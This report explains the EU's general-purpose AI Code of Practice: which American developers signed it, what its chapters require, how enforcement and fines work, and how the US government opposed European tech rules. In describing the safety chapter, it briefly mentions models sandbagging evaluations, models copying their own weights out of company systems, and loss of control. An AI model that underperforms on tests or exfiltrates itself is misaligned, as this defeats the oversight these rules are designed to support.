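# How American AI developers responded to the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice while Washington opposed it

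## The Code, the law behind it and who has signed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary guide to how developers of AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while those that don't must comply some other way.

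In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission asking it not to adopt the Code. On 1 August, when the Commission released the first list of signatories, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed one of the three chapters, and Meta refused to sign any. Most of the large American developers thus signed a text their government had opposed, a few months after President Trump had revoked the executive order under which developers of the most powerful models reported their safety tests to Washington.

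### The AI Act and the models it covers

The AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a binding law that entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, and the next covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that scores exams or decides who gets credit.

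That scheme is hard to apply to a model that can score exams, write code and draft contracts, because nobody knows in advance which of these a customer will want. The Act therefore has separate duties for what it calls general-purpose AI models. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it has its headquarters. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that American and Chinese developers therefore come under the Act if they make their models available in the EU.

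The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a smaller group meant to cover the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do large-scale damage. Because capability is difficult to define in a statute, Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A provider can argue that its model does not pose such risks even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Providers whose models will fall into the group must notify the AI Office without delay, according to EUbusiness's account of the Commission's guidelines.

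The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers, so an American company deals with one regulator in Brussels for its general-purpose models rather than 27 national ones.

The Code's chapters follow this division of the law. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Transparency and Copyright chapters give every provider a way to show that it meets Article 53 of the Act. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter covers the policy each provider must have for complying with EU copyright law. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. It describes how they should assess and manage severe risks. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, a provider without a systemic-risk model can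 still sign this chapter but must specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

### How the Code was written

Independent experts, rather than the Commission, drafted the Code. The AI Office chose them as chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter, according to the preface to Digital Watch's copy of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen of them produced the final version, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders included model providers, academics, small companies, rightsholders and civil society groups.

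Work on the Code began in September 2024 and went through three drafts, with a round of comments on each. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, calls the published text the fourth and final version and counts 40 measures in it, five of them on copyright. The Code was due in May 2025 but came out in July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Kroet (2025) wrote in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* that nobody could tell at that point how many companies would sign.

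Both sides complained throughout, including about the last weeks. Andrews collected the reactions in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed provisions on public transparency and weakened those on risk assessment. They also objected that nobody had consulted Parliament about such large changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. Brando Benifei, a member of the group who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, said separately that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

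Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, a trade body for technology companies, called the final version of the Code too prescriptive and said it went beyond the AI Act. He granted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

The legislators and the lobbyist agree that the safety part became lighter between the third draft and the final version, though they disagree about whether that was good. If they're right, the text American companies had before them in July was milder on safety than the draft Washington had objected to in April. That would make the signatures a little less surprising, but it would not explain them, since de Champris still thought signing would burden a company more than staying out.

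### When the duties apply

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that the Commission can also get access to a model to evaluate it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

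Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This extension covers a model released in June 2025, but not a successor released that September, which had to comply from its first day on sale. The leading developers replace their main models several times a year, so by the time enforcement began the extension covered little of what they were selling.

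The dates for general-purpose models also stayed the same while other parts of the AI Act faced delays. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that would postpone the duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

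### Who has signed

The AI Office opened the Code for signature on 17 July 2025, and the European Commission promised in its notice *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to publish a list of signatories two weeks later, on 1 August. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported that providers with a model already on the market needed to sign before that date. However, the Commission set no deadline in its FAQ and only asked existing providers to sign by then, so a company that stayed out in 2025 can still sign.

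Twenty-six companies were on the first list, with xAI in a separate note underneath. The table gives the position of each of the main American developers on 9 September 2026. Each position was the same as it had been thirteen months earlier.

| Position on the Commission's list | American developers |
|---|---|
| Listed as signatories, no chapter excepted | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer |
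| Listed for the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Not listed | Apple, Meta, Nvidia |

ServiceNow and Writer, in the first row, sell AI software to businesses. The rest of the list is mostly European, including Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany, but Cohere is Canadian.

For some of the companies in the first row, the evidence does not establish that they signed all three chapters. Just before the deadline, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the company would endorse the Transparency and Copyright chapters but not the one on systemic risk, because it had given up building frontier models. Yet the Commission lists Aleph Alpha without any remark. The company may have changed its mind, but more likely the Commission adds a remark only where the missing chapter matters. The chapters that xAI left out correspond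 to duties that every provider has, and the Commission notes under the list that xAI must meet those duties by "alternative adequate means". A company with no systemic-risk model has no Article 55 duties, so the Commission would have nothing to note.

On that reading, the companies with frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most clearly) signed all three chapters, since the list would otherwise have noted a safety exception, as it noted xAI's partial signing. The listing alone doesn't show whether IBM, ServiceNow and Writer committed to the safety chapter.

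In the last row, Meta publicly announced its refusal, while Apple and Nvidia are missing from the list of signatories even though both develop their own models. The list doesn't show whether they decided against the Code, think they don't need it or never considered it. Absence from the list is also not quite proof that a company hasn't signed, because the FAQ provides for publication only "for those signatories that agree". A large company would seem to have little reason to sign quietly, though, since much of the benefit comes from being seen to sign.

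No large Chinese developer has signed either, although most of the leading American ones have. TechInformed reported in August 2025 that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and in September 2026 Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had still not signed. The American government's complaint that Brussels was pressuring American firms has to be considered alongside the fact that Chinese firms did not sign, even though the same law applies to them if they offer their models in Europe.

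### How the list has changed

The list of signatories grew at first and then shrank. A copy of the Commission's page saved on 17 April 2026, which may show an earlier version of the page, has 28 names. The two additions are Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models, and the French software company LINAGORA. The copy also lists "re-inventa" in place of Re-AuditIA, one of the original signatories, in what looks like a change of name.

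By 1 August 2026 the list had shrunk to 21 names. Eight earlier names were no longer on it: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta had been added. On 9 September the page showed the same 21 names, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter.

The Commission gives no reason there for the eight departures. Signatories may withdraw at any time, so the companies may have chosen to leave. The timing would fit, because the shorter list was in place the day before the AI Office got its enforcement powers. Or the Commission may have removed names that didn't belong on the list. It had let "potential future" providers sign in 2025, and none of the eight is a well-known developer of general-purpose models, so some of them may never have had a model the Code applied to. All eight were among the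 smaller signatories. Every large American company that signed in the summer of 2025 was still on the list a year later, although Washington had had that year to persuade them to withdraw.

The page now also mentions a Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. Its job is to help companies apply the Code consistently.

There has been some confusion about Meta because it signed a second code with a similar name. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which the Commission opened for signature in 2026, covers the marking and labelling of synthetic text, images and sound. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission (2026) lists Meta among them, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two codes are separate, and Meta has still not signed the general-purpose Code.

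## What a signature commits a company to and what it changes in law

Most of the work a full signature requires is in the Safety and Security chapter. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments in that chapter and one each in the Transparency and Copyright chapters. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the nine experts who drafted the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they meant. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the law's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission to find ways to keep the group small.

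### Before a model goes on sale

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, its policy for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what to do about them. The framework must describe the company's risk levels, the protections each level requires and who in the company is responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. If governments or other outsiders influence whether a model goes ahead, the framework must explain how.

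The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, it must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and record any cases where it hasn't. The company can change the framework but must log each change and the reason for it.

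The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice. They define best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best at the time. The standard should therefore rise as the leading companies get more careful. It's less clear what would happen to it if they all became less careful.

Next, the company works out which systemic risks its model could pose. It always has to consider four:

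- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much more damaging.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
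- Harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

It also has to look for other risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each could come about.

Then the company tests the model for each risk. For biological weapons, this could mean asking the model expert questions about viruses, or measuring how much further people get on a task with its help than without it. The testers have to get as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could. If the model refuses to answer, the test reveals little about what someone could do with it after removing the safeguards. The testers must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs worse on purpose. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, which is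 a long time for companies that release several models a year.

The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate in numbers or as a rating such as "moderate" or "critical."

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set itself in the framework. For each of the four risks above, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must explain why using these levels keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the protections fail. If the risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. Otherwise, it must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model, add protections, and repeat the assessment.

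This is a real rule about when to stop, but each company sets its own limit. Two signatories could build equally dangerous models and reach different decisions, each following its own framework. The main check is that the AI Office sees the company's justification and can challenge it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the drafters cut detail about these frameworks from the final text and relied more on general principles. It suggests that the Commission may hope companies will reach a consensus among themselves.

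The company also chooses its protections. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask, or at first give access only to vetted customers. The protections must work even when people try to get around them.

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Signatories therefore have to protect the weights against at least two kinds of attacker. One kind is an outside group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The other kind is insiders, including employees and AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The chapter lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, checking the backgrounds of staff with access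 and running models in isolated environments, but a company can use others that achieve the same aims.

The security minimum doesn't explicitly include hackers working for a state, who could have far more time and money. But companies must also plan for "other expected threat actors", and a leading American developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect interest from foreign governments. The security commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

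Signatories also have to bring in external evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the company. Under one of two exceptions, a company that searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators can go ahead without them, but it has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter because few organisations do this work.

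The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must see no materially different way for it to cause harm. The earlier model can be one that was on the market before the Code was published, even if it never went through the full process, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The exception should help mostly with smaller and cheaper models, since a new flagship model is usually more capable than the last.

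Finally, the company puts everything into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on the market. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

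The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release. The public may see much less of it, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. Signatories can't redact the AI Office's copy except where national security laws require it. For an American company those would include American laws, so Washington could in principle limit what a signatory sends to Brussels without the company breaking the Code.

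### After the release

The company has to keep monitoring the model once people are using it. It can do this by collecting feedback from users, paying people who find flaws, or looking for signs of misuse on public forums. It also has to give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

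The company must update the Model Report if something undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

When a serious incident happens, the company has to send the AI Office a first report. The deadline depends on the harm:

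| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

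The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. After its first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

These deadlines show most clearly what the Code adds to the law. Article 55 requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no time limit, while the Code sets specific limits for signatories.

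The remaining commitments require the company to decide who is responsible for each risk, give those people enough staff and computing power, and keep records. One way to meet the commitment on responsibilities is to have risk management monitored by a senior executive who isn't also in charge of research or products. As an example of a healthy risk culture, Samwald and colleagues also mention not retaliating against employees who take concerns to the authorities.

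### Transparency and copyright

The Transparency chapter is mostly about documentation. A signatory describes each of its models, keeps the description up to date, gives it to the AI Office on request and supplies relevant information to companies that build products on the model. The chapter's standard form covers how the company developed the model and how others can use it. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* describes completing the form as part of the commitment, but according to a law-firm summary on LexBlog, signatories can provide the same information in another way. The Act also requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content, and the Commission has a separate template for that.

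A signatory to the Copyright chapter agrees to write a copyright policy and follow rules for its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. The crawlers may not bypass paywalls and must respect rights reservations, which are notices that a rightsholder doesn't want its work used. A common one is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit. The signatory must also take steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works, and give rightsholders a contact for complaints. EPRS counts five points under the measure on rights reservations alone. Paul, Weiss saw the crawling rules as some of the clearest obligations in the Code and thought they could become a focus of enforcement. That seems plausible, since a website's owner can check whether a crawler ignored robots.txt far more easily than anyone outside a company can check its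 estimate of biological risk.

### What the finding of adequacy means

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act let providers rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, assess whether a code is adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that they found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

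The finding means the regulator accepts the Code as a way of meeting the Act's duties. A signatory doesn't have to argue, for instance, that a safety framework followed by a Model Report is a suitable way to manage systemic risk, but it still has to show that its own framework and report are good enough. The Code remains voluntary. The Commission could go further and approve it through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation, which would give it general validity across the EU.

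In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explained that complying with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, brings a "presumption of conformity", while adhering to a code does not. If a harmonised standard described how to test models for cyber risks, the Commission would have to presume that a company following it had met the corresponding duty, and would need grounds to conclude otherwise. A company following the Code has an accepted method but no such presumption. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the chapter's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

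The European Commission regards the Code as a temporary tool until standards are ready. In its Q&A on the final text, it maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, but Meta disputes this.

### The same model with and without a signature

Suppose two companies are about to release identical models, well above the threshold for systemic risk. One has signed all three chapters of the Code and the other has signed none. They have the same duties under the Act but would deal with the AI Office quite differently.

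| | Signed all three chapters | Signed none |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission of a systemic-risk model | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Evidence of safety measures | Safety framework and Model Report, with the contents the Code lists | A report on the company's own measures and an explanation of how they meet the Act |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days | Without undue delay |
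| Focus of supervision | Whether the company follows the Code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Further questions | Fewer, if the AI Office does as it has said | Possibly more requests for information and for access to test the model |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

Signatories and non-signatories would both send their documents through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists a separate category on the platform for reports from companies that haven't signed. There is no fixed form for showing "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

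The Commission does suggest one, however, which is that a company outside the Code could carry out a "gap analysis", comparing its measures with the Code's and explaining how they still comply with the Act. If our non-signatory didn't use external evaluators, for example, it might explain what other evidence it had that its tests were reliable. This makes the Code a reference point even for companies that reject it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* summed up the Commission's position as "The Code is King".

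The Commission's guidelines say that companies that don't sign the code "may" receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they comply. The office would typically need more detail from them, including about changes to a model after its release. But the guidelines don't commit the office to making more requests, and they aren't legally binding, so a signatory has no right to a lighter inspection.

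It's hard to tell from the rules alone whether signing means more or less work. A signatory has to produce a long report whether or not anyone asks. A company that doesn't sign can choose its own methods and might write something shorter, but it risks the AI Office finding the result inadequate. Signing saves effort only if the AI Office would otherwise ask for about as much as the Code requires. For a developer that already does most of what is in the safety chapter, signing should add little work.

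A company that signs only some of the chapters, as xAI did, gets the advantages only for those.

### The first year

The Commission promised to be patient with signatories at first. It explained that the Code had come out only weeks before the duties began, and that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place. If a signatory didn't implement everything immediately, the AI Office would regard it as acting in good faith and help it comply.

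The European Commission worded this promise in two ways. In its FAQ on signing, it wrote that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. In its Q&A on the final text, it wrote more firmly that during the first year the AI Office would not consider the commitments broken and would not reproach the companies for violating the AI Act.

Even the firmer version gave signatories less than it seems to, because companies outside the Code were also safe from fines that year. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, and the European Commission guidelines offered help to any provider that needed time to adapt. Signatories mainly gained some added assurance about how the AI Office would later view their early shortcomings. The leniency ended for both groups on 2 August 2026.

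### How large a fine could be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. If the Commission fined Google in 2026 and counted the turnover of the whole group, the calculation would be:

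0.03 × $403 billion ≈ $12.1 billion

The ceiling would be about $12.1 billion, because that is far above the fixed amount of €15 million. The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, lists a maximum fine of 3% or €15 million under Article 101 for general-purpose models, and a separate one of 7% or €35 million under Article 99 for practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. People sometimes quote 7% as the Act's maximum fine, which would come to about $28 billion for Alphabet. A developer could face that higher fine if it used AI for a banned practice itself, but not for failing in its duties as a provider of a general-purpose model.

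The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. The grounds listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information, giving incorrect or misleading answers, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested and refusing access to a model for evaluation.

Neither declining to sign the Code nor breaking a promise in it is in itself grounds for a fine under the Act. If a signatory reported a serious cybersecurity breach after seven days instead of five, it would miss the Code's deadline, but to fine it for the delay the Commission would have to show that seven days was an "undue delay" under the Act. The company could no longer cite the Code as proof that it had reported in time, however, and would have to explain why seven days was reasonable.

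Following the Code can also reduce a fine. Under its guidelines, the European Commission may treat commitments that a company has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor. A company that signed but did little to implement the Code would have nothing to cite. There is no set reduction, so nobody can yet estimate how much a company would save.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Many of the Code's terms, such as "adequate" and "appropriate", are open to interpretation. Signatories discuss how to interpret them with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. Companies that haven't signed therefore miss a regular chance to hear how their regulator reads the Code and to argue for a different reading.

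The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters. The German trade publication Digital Magazin reported that the AI Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, the day after its enforcement powers began.

One subject was monitoring after release. The AI Office explained how information about the way people use a model could inform the assessment of systemic risk. For example, a company might find little cyber risk when testing a model before release, then revise its estimate after usage data shows customers combining the model with hacking tools in a way the testers hadn't tried. The Code has required monitoring after release since July 2025, so Digital Magazin overstated the change when it presented this as a shift from one-off testing to continuous observation. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and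 copyright obligations* describes the AI Office's explanation more modestly, as a presentation on how usage analysis can support monitoring.

The meeting also covered "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company release a riskier model than it otherwise would if competitors already offer a comparably unsafe one, on the grounds that its own release adds little danger. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office would accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure, and pointing to a competitor would not be enough. Companies choose their own risk limits, and those limits would mean little if each company could relax them whenever a rival did. The AI Office had not yet presented a final method for judging marginal risk claims.

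On copyright, the AI Office explained that signatories must publish which crawlers they use, how these handle robots.txt and what else they do to detect and respect rights reservations. Rightsholders should also be able to get automatic notice when this information changes. A newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of training data needs an up-to-date list of the crawlers to block.

The Taskforce can't rewrite the Code, but its discussions may affect what the text means in practice. Signatories to the safety chapter accept that it should be interpreted in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. It's uncertain whether an account of a Taskforce meeting counts as guidance, but a company would be taking a risk if it ignored a reading that its supervisor had explained to it at one.

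### Updates and withdrawal

A signature covers only the version of the Code that the company signed, so a company that signed in 2025 has not agreed in advance to anything stricter. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version.

A signatory can also leave at any time, and the European Commission FAQ mentions no notice period or penalty. It would then be in the same position as the non-signatory above and would have to explain how else it complies. It would probably face harder questions than a company that had never signed, because the AI Office would already have its framework and Model Reports and could ask which measures it had dropped. It would be free of the Code's specific promises, such as the five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act would still require it to evaluate its systemic-risk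 models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

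## How the US government opposed the Code and other European technology rules

The US government opposed European technology rules while American developers were signing the Code and throughout the following year. Most of its objections concerned other laws. These included the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest online platforms treat competitors and business customers, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal and harmful content online, and several European countries' digital services taxes on the revenue of large online companies.

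The administration is known to have addressed the Code directly twice, in the letter of April 2025 and in its complaint on 1 August that Brussels was forcing American companies to sign. The table lists the main actions and their targets.

| Date | What the US government did | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President Vance's speech in Paris | Heavy AI regulation, and European rules for American technology companies |
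| 21 February 2025 | Presidential memorandum on foreign fines | Digital services taxes, with the DMA and DSA |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US mission to the EU | The Code, and the AI Act more broadly |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | AI governance in international bodies |
| 25 August 2025 | Tariff threat | Digital taxes, and laws like the DMA and DSA |
| 16 December 2025 | Threat against named European companies | EU treatment of American service companies |
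| 23 December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | Regulation and policing of online content |
| 24 July 2026 | Announcement of a trade investigation | Fines on American technology companies |
| September 2026 | Request to join X's court case | A fine under the DSA |
| 25 November 2026 | Proposed tariffs on 14 economies | Excess industrial capacity |

### The first warnings

JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris three weeks after taking office. He warned that it would be a "terrible mistake" for European countries to put more pressure on American technology companies, as quoted in Fortune, but announced no penalty. He also argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

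Ten days later, Trump issued a memorandum titled *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*. In it, he told officials to consider tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American companies unfairly. The memorandum mainly concerned digital services taxes, but the White House announced that the administration would also scrutinize the DMA and DSA.

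The obvious tool was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade official, investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. Trump's first administration used it against digital services taxes in 11 jurisdictions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). USTR found that some of the taxes discriminated against American companies, then suspended its tariffs to leave time for negotiations.

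The memorandum raised the possibility of reviving those cases. By October 2026 USTR had opened no new investigation into digital taxes. Trump had, however, threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

### The letter about the Code

*US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported on 25 April that the US mission had sent its letter to the European Commission and several European governments. Writing to the governments made sense because their representatives would help assess whether the Code was adequate. The mission objected to the third draft, which the AI Office had published in March.

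The letter isn't public, so *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) relies on people familiar with it. According to one of them, the mission called the Code excessively burdensome and detailed its concerns about both the Code and the AI Act as a whole. The mission also offered to make American technology experts available to EU officials who wanted further clarification. The reported details don't identify which measures the mission wanted changed.

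Accounts differ on how much the mission asked for. Volpicelli and colleagues reported that it opposed adopting the Code "in its current form", as did Bertuzzi and Whitford. Agence Europe, in *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, wrote that it insisted on withdrawal. The milder version is more likely, because Agence Europe was relaying the Bloomberg story by Volpicelli and colleagues, and an offer of experts makes more sense from a government that wants changes than from one that wants the Code withdrawn.

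A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the letter had arrived. According to Agence Europe's headline, the Commission would go ahead, and it did.

Volpicelli and colleagues mention no threat of tariffs or other penalties in the letter. The Commission had just fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under the DMA, and that same week a spokesman for the White House's National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion". The administration treated the Code as a bad rule that experts could discuss, but the DMA fines as an attack.

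### The trade deal and the August threat

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, thirteen days after the Code, criticised too many international efforts on AI governance for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. But the plan was referring to organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD, and it proposed no penalty for the EU or for companies that signed its Code.

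Later that month Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, agreed on a trade deal at Turnberry, Trump's golf course in Scotland. It capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. In the Joint Statement of 21 August, which set out the terms, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecom companies would charge large online services for the traffic they generate. It did not promise to change the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA.

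Four days after the Joint Statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes, digital services legislation or digital markets regulations. The last two phrases closely match the names of the DSA and the DMA. He did not list AI legislation, although the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply three weeks earlier and the dispute over signatures was recent.

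In September, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law for abusing its position in online advertising. Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation in response, but USTR did not open one.

### December 2025

The next dispute was over Elon Musk's social network X, which the Commission fined €120 million on 5 December in the first penalty under the DSA. The Commission found X's paid blue checkmarks misleading and its advertising data too opaque, and objected that researchers couldn't access public data. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms", according to International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*.

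On 16 December USTR announced that it would use "every tool at its disposal" if the EU and its member states kept restricting American service companies. The statement, which Transport Topics reproduced in part, mentioned fees and restrictions on foreign services. The threat was new because tariffs apply to goods and do little to a company that sells software. Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that USTR also named companies it might target, including DHL, Siemens and Spotify, and that countries copying the EU's approach could expect similar treatment.

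Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists more of the companies, including Mistral AI, which signed the Code. USTR complained that these companies had enjoyed free access to the American market for years while American companies faced restrictions in Europe. It named Mistral because it was a successful European technology company, not because it had signed the Code. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that a Section 301 investigation was in preparation, but the Congressional Research Service's list of these investigations, which runs to October 2026, includes none on EU digital rules.

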